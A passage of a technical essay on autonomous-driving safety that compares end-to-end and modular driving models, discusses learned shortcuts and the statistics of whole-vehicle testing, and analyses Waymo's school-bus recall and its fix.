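The California DMV also asks mostly for evidence about how individual cars perform. Under its 2025 draft rules, a company that wanted to amend a deployment permit would have to test for at least 25,000 autonomous miles across the intended operating conditions, with a different rule for heavy trucks. That is only 25 miles per car for a fleet of 1,000. A handful of test cars could meet the requirement without showing what happens when the whole fleet encounters the same storm or road closure.

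## Whether end-to-end learning removes interface hazards or hides them

In Tempe, Uber's software lost a pedestrian's tracking history because of a rule engineers had written for handling relabelled objects. An end-to-end driving model need not contain such a rule, because training determines what information the network passes from perception to planning. Supporters expect this to eliminate a whole class of interaction accidents, but critics expect the same kinds of accident to occur with causes that are harder to find.

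### How training replaces the interface

Most end-to-end models learn to drive by imitation. Developers record the sensor data and path of an expert driver, which can be a person or a program that drives well in a simulator. The network receives the sensor data and outputs its own path, often as a few points that the car should reach at half-second intervals. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to bring this path closer to the expert's.

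Suppose an encoder with weights θ turns sensor data into features z, which are lists of numbers, and a planner turns z into a path a. Training reduces the error L, the distance between a and the expert's path. The encoder's weights affect the error as follows:

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂a)(∂a/∂z)(∂z/∂θ).

The middle factor measures how the path responds to the features, so training can adjust the encoder to produce features that help the planner. In a modular stack, engineers decide the form of z in advance, such as a list of labelled objects. They usually train the detector to match human labels, without considering how the planner will use its output.

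*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) describes a learned interface of this kind. DrivoR, a research model, compresses its camera images into 64 tokens, each a list of numbers. Its planner uses the tokens to propose several paths, then scores the paths and picks the best. An engineer could print out the tokens, but no specification defines what each number means.

### Designs that share the name

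The term "end-to-end" covers several designs. A fully merged network turns sensor data into a path without separate modules for each task. Other models keep modules for tasks such as tracking and forecasting, but developers train them together and let them exchange learned features. Developers can also put hand-written checks around a learned planner.

UniAD, a research model from 2023, combines jointly trained modules with a hand-written check. After its network plans a path, a separate program moves the path away from the predicted positions of other vehicles. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) therefore places UniAD close to the hybrid category, although researchers usually call it end-to-end. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), modern models often have intermediate representations, so what matters is how developers train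 and evaluate them.

Waymo says it uses a mixed design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trainable end to end and whose components exchange learned features. The model also produces readable outputs, such as objects and road layout. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a presentation by the head of Waymo's machine-learning platform, shows that the part that combines the sensors outputs both objects and learned features. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software warned that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because some of its competitors rely on such systems.

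The chipmaker Nvidia has released driving models called Alpamayo. In these models, a language model writes a one-sentence reason for a manoeuvre and passes its output to a second network, which produces the path. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi further trained an end-to-end model by having it drive in simulation. Xiaomi reports fewer collisions in 1,000 test scenes, but its own world model generated both the training and the test simulations. Neither company's research shows what software runs in cars on sale.

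### The case that the hazards disappear

The argument that end-to-end learning removes interface hazards assumes that hand-written interfaces discard information the planner needs, and that joint training passes it on. If both assumptions are true, failures caused by discarded information should disappear.

Hand-written interfaces can discard important information. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, studied a learned planner that receives a list of the true positions of objects in the simulator CARLA. In one type of scenario, oncoming vehicles drift into the car's lane, sometimes with a fence on the car's other side. The program that PlanT 2.0 imitates takes the fence into account, but the list does not include fences, and the car repeatedly hit them.

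The premise about joint training is weaker. Training preserves a detail only if it helps reproduce the expert's paths in the training data. If almost nobody in that data pushes a bicycle across a road, training does little to make the network distinguish a person pushing one from a cyclist riding along the lane. The information might then be lost inside the encoder, just as it can be at a hand-written interface.

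More information can also make driving worse, because it gives the planner more opportunities to rely on the wrong clue. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that compressing perception output before it reaches the planner made closed-loop driving substantially more robust. Gerstenecker and colleagues did not give PlanT 2.0 the car's current speed because including it reduced performance in early experiments.

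### Comparisons in closed loop

In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested whether more information is enough to make a jointly trained planner drive better than a hand-written one that receives only a summary. Look replaced UniAD's own planner, which uses learned features from UniAD's other modules, with 16 hand-written ones. These used only readable information, such as detected objects, their forecast paths and the outline of the road.

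Look ran all the planners in 436 closed-loop scenarios with realistic images. The driving score, out of 100, combines progress along the route with safety and comfort. UniAD's planner scored 32.0, and nine of the 16 hand-written planners did better. The best of these scored 41.8 and hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. It had no advantage over UniAD's planner when another car steered towards it, because UniAD's forecasts did not include this.

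UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those cases, the best hand-written planner completed the route, and Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner rather than its perception. That conclusion is slightly too strong. Both planners used the same perception network but received different images once their paths diverged, so the hand-written planner may sometimes have had an easier view.

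The simulator also did not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which helps a planner that steers around parked cars. A newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. So although the experiment shows that access to richer features did not make UniAD's planner safer, it does not show that hand-written planners are better in general.

In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025) ran eight planners in CARLA. This table shows average driving scores for three of them.

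| Planner | Input | Whole routes | Single traffic scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite, hand-written | True positions of objects | 72.0 | 53.1 |
| PlanT 2.0, learned | True positions of objects | 75.1 | 53.0 |
| TransFuser++, end-to-end | Camera and lidar | 53.6 | 55.9 |

The end-to-end model's average score on whole routes is much lower, mostly because of one of the four sets of routes, in which it scored 2.5 and completed less than 5% of the distance. Across the other three sets it averaged 70.6, compared with 74.7 for PDM-Lite, which did not have to detect anything. The learned and hand-written planners that received the same kind of information scored about equally, so these results give little reason to think that either approach is inherently safer.

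### Shortcuts inside the network

Critics argue that the planner still depends on perception when both are inside one network, but that nobody has written down the assumptions that connect them. Research on shortcuts supports this view. A shortcut is a clue that works in the training data but has the wrong relationship to the situation on the road.

The car's own motion is one such clue. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network that received the car's speed, acceleration, heading and navigation command, but no camera images. On recorded drives, its planned path was on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's. UniAD, an end-to-end model that received camera images as well as the same kind of motion information, was 0.46 metres off, and VAD, another end-to-end model, was 0.37 metres off.

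Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank images. Its object detection fell to zero, but its path error rose only to 0.46 metres. When they kept the original images but halved the speed reported to the planner, the error rose to 3.19 metres. The blank images did increase VAD's collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%, so the cameras had some effect.

The shortcut works partly because almost three quarters of the recordings show the car driving straight ahead. If a human driver has started to brake for a pedestrian, the car's deceleration is also a clue that it should keep slowing down. A network that brakes mainly when the car is already braking can therefore do well on recordings, even though a driverless car would have no human to start the braking.

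Newer tests have reduced this problem but not eliminated it. Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's live camera images with stored features from earlier drives at the same place. The stored features could show the road layout and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but not the current traffic. The table compares this version with the original on several benchmarks, all scored out of 100.

| Test | With live cameras | With stored features |
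|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, one four-second plan per recorded scene | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| RealEngine, one plan per scene | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 |
| RealEngine, closed loop with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 |
| Bench2Drive, closed-loop routes in CARLA | 61.0 | 34.7 |

A car that cannot detect the traffic around it can therefore do almost as well on NAVSIM as one with cameras. The original model's NAVSIM score cannot show whether it pays attention to traffic. The closed-loop tests distinguish the two versions much better, although RealEngine's results come from only a few dozen scenes.

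PlanT 2.0 provides a clearer example of a hidden assumption. The expert program that generated its training data passed obstacles only when the oncoming lane was clear, so a car at an angle to its lane nearly always had a clear road in that data. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the simulated car while oncoming traffic blocked the way. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. The network had apparently learned to use the car's angle as a sign that the road was clear.

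PlanT 2.0 relied on the assumption that if the car has begun to turn out, the oncoming lane is free. An engineer could have written this into a contract, but nobody did because nobody had chosen it. Researchers found the assumption by changing one input at a time, so it is too strong to claim that no one can state such assumptions. They also found that PlanT 2.0 often accelerated after a collision, because its training data contained only successful drives. Accelerating could be disastrous in a situation like the Cruise crash.

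PlanT 2.0 learned these shortcuts by imitating a predictable expert. Merging perception and planning did not cause them, because the model receives a hand-written list of objects. A modular stack with a learned planner could therefore also contain hidden assumptions. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect the same problems in models that use cameras, since these often learn from the same data.

Researchers disagree about how to prevent shortcuts. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied training data. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes shortcuts to designs that give the planner direct access to the car's motion, and separates that information from scene perception. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes them to training that relies too heavily on the expert's path, and uses perception to guide the planner instead. With that change,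 a standard model achieved a driving score of 78 on Bench2Drive but succeeded in fewer than half of the tests.

### Written reasons as a readable interface

Models that explain their decisions in words can solve the problem only if the planned path depends on the explanation. Engineers could then read the explanation as they would a message between modules.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the explanations of four models and measured how far the planned path moved. Since any change of wording might alter the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 was the most responsive to meaning, but even in that model, reversing the decision in the explanation moved the path at most about a fifth as much as blanking the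 camera images did.

Alpamayo-1.5's explanation also specified left or right in 155 scenes, but the model's path ended on that side in only 71. For another model, AutoVLA, the path and explanation agreed in 187 of 202 scenes on a different dataset. The measure may wrongly count some small manoeuvres as mismatches, because a car that moves slightly left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it started. Even so, an explanation that agrees with the path about half the time is a poor basis for a safety argument.

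### Interfaces at the edges

End-to-end learning may move the interfaces rather than remove or hide their hazards. An end-to-end model still exchanges information with sensors, maps, brakes, safety checks and human supervisors, and its developers still have to supply training data.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of UniAD's hand-written check on recorded scenes. The check reduced the rate of collisions with other road users from 0.62% to 0.51%, but it raised the rate at which planned paths crossed the kerb from 1.72% to 7.83%. It moved paths away from vehicles as its developers intended, but they had not given it the position of the road's edge. The learned planner and the check created a hazard together, as in an interaction accident between two conventional modules.

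There is a similar interface between the planner and the brakes. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that a path with a time attached to each point also encodes how quickly the training vehicle could accelerate and brake. Suppose a network is trained on a car that can brake at 8 m/s², so it learns to begin an emergency stop from 50 km/h about 12 metres before an obstacle. If the same network is installed in a heavier car that can brake at only 6.2 m/s², the car will still be travelling at about 24 km/h when it reaches the obstacle. Retraining might fix this, but only if someone realises that the old training data came from a car with different brakes.

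Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, extended the hazard analysis method STPA to cover both the development and operation of an end-to-end system. They applied it to a Level 3 function for motorway driving with jointly trained modules and listed 14 representative unsafe control actions. The table shows examples from each stage.

| Stage | Number listed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Designing training scenes | 2 | No scenes of vehicles weaving where slip roads join and leave the motorway |
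| Preparing data | 3 | A map omits temporary speed limits at roadworks |
| Training the model | 4 | The model poorly predicts other drivers' lane changes |
| Checking the model | 2 | The checking software misses conflicting paths in dense traffic |
| Driving | 3 | The car does not ask the driver to take over when it leaves its operational design domain |

Ten of the 14 examples arise outside model training, which fits the view that interfaces move to the edges. However, Kou and colleagues chose them from a longer analysis, so the proportion may not be typical.

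Their explanation of the lane-change problem includes an ordinary interface fault inside the model. A delay between modules can leave the planner with outdated predictions, and joint training does not guarantee that information arrives on time. The safety requirement they derive calls for "low-latency" sharing of features but sets no time limit, so engineers cannot yet test whether a car meets it.

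Kou and colleagues argue that ordinary STPA would have missed most of the 14, but they did not have another team apply ordinary STPA to the same system. STPA also allows analysts to include the development process in the control structure. The study was done on paper, without driving tests. It shows that engineers can find plausible hazards around an end-to-end model, but it does not describe what the learned features must mean for the planner to use them safely.

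### What a crash investigator could reconstruct

The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's software logged a label and a predicted path for the pedestrian. A fully merged network might leave only sensor data, internal features and a series of planned paths. Investigators could still replay the sensor data with one change, such as removing the bicycle, and check whether the planned path differed. They would need the exact version of the network that was driving.

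Readable outputs would help, but they could also mislead. If a model lists a pedestrian correctly while its planner relies mainly on learned features, the log might show that the car had detected her but not why it kept going.

Waymo's recall filing on its construction-zone incidents left open whether poor recognition, wrong priorities or both caused them. An engineer would want to know the cause of each incident, because poor recognition calls for better perception, while wrong priorities call for different planning. The filing does not show whether Waymo's use of learned features made the cause harder to determine.

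### A test for hidden dependence

Whether a dependence is hidden can be tested by changing one factor, holding everything else fixed and checking whether the plan changes. For a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road, the factor could be what she appears to be. Engineers could run three versions of the same simulated scene:

- A woman pushes a bicycle across the road.
- Halfway across, a cyclist riding at walking pace replaces her and continues along the same line.
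- Halfway across, a different woman pushing a bicycle replaces her and continues along the same line.

The third version is a control, because a network might react to any sudden change in the image. The effect of the apparent class is d₂ − d₃, where d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the path planned in the first version to the paths planned in the second and third. Manalu and colleagues used paraphrases as a control in the same way.

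Some change in the plan is reasonable when an object's apparent class changes, because a cyclist can speed up more quickly than a pedestrian. Engineers therefore also need a safety-based limit on how much the plan can change. Two and a half seconds before the Tempe impact, Uber's car had about 0.3 seconds left before it had to brake. At that point, the car would fail the test if a change in apparent class delayed braking by more than 0.3 seconds.

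Recording both the network's plan and the final command to the brakes would help to distinguish the three positions.

| Result | Network's plan | Final command |
|---|---|---|
| The dependence is gone, at least in this scene | Still brakes in time | Still brakes in time |
| The dependence is inside the network | Brakes too late | Brakes too late, unless a check intervenes |
| The dependence has moved to a check | Still brakes in time | Brakes too late |

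Engineers could have predicted the test result for Uber's 2018 software by reading its rules, but they would have to run the test on an end-to-end model. The network might retain the pedestrian's movement in its features, or it might have learned to predict that anything resembling a cyclist in a traffic lane will continue along that lane.

Several studies have made similar changes, though none switched an object's class while the object was moving. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a simulated construction site and left the warning sign in the lane. PlanT 2.0 then planned a path straight through the sign, which suggests it had learned to avoid the cones rather than the obstruction.

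Manalu and colleagues erased an important object from real camera images but left the record of the car's motion unchanged. The models' explanations stopped mentioning the object, but the models' paths did not always follow the new explanations. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes a change in words, such as a parked truck drifting towards the car's lane, and asks the model for a new path. This tests whether a model can reason about a described change, but the model may respond differently when the truck actually moves.

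Passing the proposed test in one scene would prove little. If engineers ran it in 300 randomly chosen scenes without a failure, they could be 95% confident that the model fails in no more than about 1% of similar scenes. They would also have to identify other factors, such as clothing, lighting or the car's own angle, and run further tests for those.

Uber's engineers could fix a failure by rewriting a single rule, but the developers of an end-to-end model would probably have to change its training data or objective and retrain it, which could alter its behaviour in test scenes it had already passed.

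## What testing the whole vehicle can and cannot replace

If safety is a property of the whole car, a company could stop arguing from the safety of components and test only the whole car. It would put its cars on the road, count what goes wrong and compare the result with human drivers. This is especially appealing for end-to-end models, whose internal messages have no specification to test against.

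### What whole-vehicle tests can catch

Driving a car on the road exercises the interactions among its components, so it can reveal links between modules that no engineer suspected. For example, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta that came out of a side street on 22 September 2025 and stopped for a school bus. The car then turned across the front of the bus and drove past its extended stop arm, near students who were getting off. A media report of the incident prompted a federal investigation, without anyone needing a theory about the software.

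Closed-loop simulation has much of the same strength, and engineers can repeat a scene thousands of times with a child stepping out at different moments. But the simulated bus, its lights and its driver behave only as programmed.

### How many miles rare harms need

Suppose serious events happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). If that chance is less than 5%, driving n miles without an event rules out the rate r at 95% confidence. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives r = 2.996/n, so n miles without an event rule out rates above about 3/n. The earlier figures of 300 test scenes and 300 million pedestrian encounters come from the same formula.

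Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.1 people per 100 million vehicle miles. To show that its cars do not exceed that rate, a company would need to drive them about 270 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, it would need about 430 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. To show that its cars cause deaths at no more than a fifth of the human rate, it would need almost 1.4 billion miles without a death.

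Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that October, according to NHTSA. At that pace, driving 270 million miles takes about two years and seven months. A larger fleet would cover that distance sooner, but the national average is an easy benchmark for a robotaxi in a city, because it includes driving on fast rural roads and by drunk drivers.

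Injuries and traffic violations are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. But using them to predict deaths requires a further argument that they rise and fall with deaths.

A car can also have a good average safety record and still be dangerous in one situation. Suppose it encounters stopped school buses on one mile in 1,000, and its rate of serious crashes on those miles is ten times its rate elsewhere. Its overall rate would be only 0.9% higher than if it were as safe near buses as elsewhere, which is far too small a difference to find in crash statistics.

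### Miles driven by earlier software

The 3/n bound holds only if the same system drove every mile, but companies keep changing their software. The version behind Waymo's school-bus recall was in wide use for about seven weeks before Waymo began replacing it. At two million miles a week, that is 14 million miles. Even driving that far without a death would rule out only death rates above about 21 per 100 million miles, nearly 20 times the human rate.

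Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that most of Waymo's 100 million miles were driven on other software versions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on mileage alone. The old miles still have some value as evidence, because a new version usually shares a lot with the previous one. But to apply that evidence to the new version, a company has to argue about what it changed and which behaviours the change could affect. Testing only the whole vehicle was supposed to avoid such arguments about components and their interactions.

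Evidence from one area or way of operating may not apply to another. A driving record from dry streets with plenty of remote assistants on duty is weak evidence about a rainy city with fewer assistants. Tests of a few cars can also miss the effects of fleet size that appeared during San Francisco's power cut.

### The school-bus recall

The school-bus violations show how quickly evidence can become outdated. This timeline combines Waymo's recall report, which NHTSA published, with the Austin school district's letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The later entries come from School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

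| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a changed method for predicting what other road users intend |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it widely |
| 22 September | First known event of the kind the recall covers |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to deploy a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
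| 20 November | Austin's school district has counted 19 violations since the start of the school year |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin's count reaches 24 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles |

According to the recall report, Waymo's software had long included a rule against blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The rule caused no known trouble around stopped school buses until Waymo changed its prediction method. The new predictions sometimes caused the software to treat the waiting car as blocking the bus. The car then moved off to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

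If this explanation is right, the defect was an interaction between an old rule and a new predictor. The predictor might have scored better than its predecessor on recorded traffic, and the rule would still have passed its old tests. The case resembles that of the aircraft signal "flaps extended", which kept its name while its source changed. The miles Waymo's cars had driven by July 2025 could not have revealed the problem, because no car had yet driven with the two together.

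Koopman doubts the explanation because many of the cars on video did not visibly stop or even slow down for the bus, whereas the recall describes cars that were stopping or had stopped and then moved off. He speculates that a switch to end-to-end learning was responsible, but the recall report does not describe how Waymo built the new predictor. His observation about the videos is stronger evidence because it suggests more than one cause.

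Waymo's own statements give some support to this. It told an Austin television station that it had met the school district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. Such data would help if the software sometimes failed to recognise the bus's signals, but would be of little use if the only problem was a rule that made cars move out of the way.

### What tests could have shown about the fix

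Waymo changed the software so that keeping out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Engineers could test this change thoroughly on the planner alone by giving it the input that a bus has its stop arm out, varying everything else, and checking that it never commands the car to move. They might even prove this for every possible prediction. But the table shows how much such a test would leave out.

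| Why a car might pass the bus | Test of the planner alone | Test of the whole car |
|---|---|---|
| It concludes that it is blocking the bus | Finds the problem | Finds it if the scene leads to that conclusion |
| It does not recognise the flashing lights | Misses it, because the test supplies the state of the lights | Finds it if the test includes similar lights and conditions |
| A remote assistant wrongly says the signals are off | Misses it unless the test includes wrong answers | Finds it only if assistants take part in the test |

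The last of these happened on 12 January 2026, about two months after the fix, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. Even a perfect correction to the rule about blocking buses could not have prevented it.

Whole-vehicle tests are therefore better for deciding whether the fix solved the problem. If some of the problem remains, component tests are better for finding out which part. Waymo wrote in its recall report that it deployed the fix after "successful validation" but did not describe the tests.

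During Waymo's staged rollout, cars with the old and new software drove at the same time for 12 days, so Waymo could have compared how often each version passed a loading school bus. To show with 95% confidence that the new software does so in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation. A fleet of 3,000 cars could collect these in one school day if each car met one loading bus. Testing the whole car is a slow way to measure deaths but can be a very quick way to measure violations, provided that someone detects them.

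### Did the fix work?

NHTSA opened its November 2026 query because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query does not establish that the fix failed.

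Those incidents show that the fix did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced their rate. The defective software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the rollout finished, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 27 school weeks, 60% would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had halved. Bot Mutiny notes that the total is confidential in NHTSA's filing, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers.

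Austin's figures are public but too small to settle the question. The school district wrote on 20 November that five violations had occurred since 5 November, when Waymo assured it that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, because the rollout lasted until 17 November.

By mid-January, roughly five school weeks later (excluding holidays), the district's count had risen by five. At the earlier average of 1.5 a week, the expected rise was seven or eight. Even if nothing had improved, a rise of five or fewer would happen about a quarter of the time.

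Waymo maintained in December 2025 that the fix was sufficient. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, and that it would not suspend service around schools. Waymo also said that, by its own figures, its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians was 12 times lower than that of human drivers. No collision had resulted from the recalled behaviour, and Waymo's recall report adds that the sensors used to avoid people kept working while a car passed a bus.

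The pedestrian figure is good evidence about Waymo's driving in general, but it could stay excellent even if the cars were unusually dangerous around school buses. Koopman's rough comparison suggests that they do worse than human drivers there. Austin had recorded 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 for every 100 cars, against about 1 for every 100 human drivers. That exaggerates the difference, because NHTSA's October 2025 figures imply that each Waymo car drove about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four or five times as far as a typical private car. Adjusted for distance, Waymo's rate would be about three times the human one. A proper comparison would also need the number of loading buses each group encountered, which neither version includes.

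By November 2026 Waymo had a better argument. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the company said it had received no school-bus citations since March. That period contains about 20 school weeks, so the 3/n bound excludes citation rates above 0.15 a week, which is a tenth of Austin's earlier rate of violations.

However, a violation does not always lead to a citation, and the first known event led to none. Waymo has also probably changed its software several times since November 2025. The clean record may therefore be evidence that later versions solved the problem, but not that the recall's fix did.

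### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case can use each kind of evidence for what it does best. Hazard analysis identifies interactions worth testing. For the school bus, an analyst using STPA would list "the planner moves off while children are boarding" as an unsafe control action and then look for reasons it might happen. When a change to the predictor is planned, the analyst should ask which rules use its output. Component tests can then check each suspected cause, and whole-vehicle tests can reveal causes the analysis missed.

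After release, developers can use operating data to check the assumptions behind the safety argument. UL 4600, the standard for safety cases, calls for safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a specific claim in the case, with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the evidence no longer supports the claim as written, even if nobody has been hurt.

One indicator for school buses could be the number of violations per 10,000 encounters with a loading bus. Another could track an assumption inside the software by counting how often it classifies the car as blocking a bus whose stop arm is out. That count would probably have risen as soon as Waymo tested the August software around school buses, perhaps before any car drove past a stopped bus. Crash rates would not have revealed the problem, because there were no crashes.

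An indicator that relies on the car's own perception misses violations caused by failures of that perception. A car that does not recognise a bus's flashing lights will not record a violation when it drives past. Cameras on Austin's buses provided an independent check, and Koopman attributes the large number of reports from Austin mainly to them. In Atlanta, reports depended on people happening to see the cars.

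NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for much of the evidence such a safety case would need, including the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered, the software version in each incident, every relevant design change since March 2020, and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a bus. The behaviour of a whole car had prompted the investigation, but NHTSA also needed information about its components, so it asked Waymo to explain the software's decisions, with views of its perception and planning where video was not enough.

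Koopman calls the school-bus violations a collapse of Waymo's safety argument. Whether he is right depends on what the argument claims. The violations undermine any claim that the company's validation reliably catches dangerous changes before release, or that a fix works once it has passed the company's tests, but they don't refute a claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Koopman would also require a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful, competent human in each specific situation, which a good average safety record cannot establish.

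A separate guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend could block any command to move while a bus has its stop arm out, whatever the predictor's output, but the guard would still have to recognise the stop arm.

An indicator also needs a planned response. Waymo's monitoring identified the event of 22 September, and its engineers investigated a rising rate in October, but the fix did not reach every car until 56 days after the first event. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating for about eight hours each school day until it could guarantee compliance, and Waymo declined. By contrast, Waymo (2026) told regulators that after the construction-zone incidents the following spring, it kept its freeway restrictions until it could identify and address the causes.

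Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated loading school buses as outside its operational design domain in the same way. School districts publish their bus stops with estimated times, so Waymo could have routed its cars around many of the stops, without stopping the whole service, while it looked for the remaining causes.
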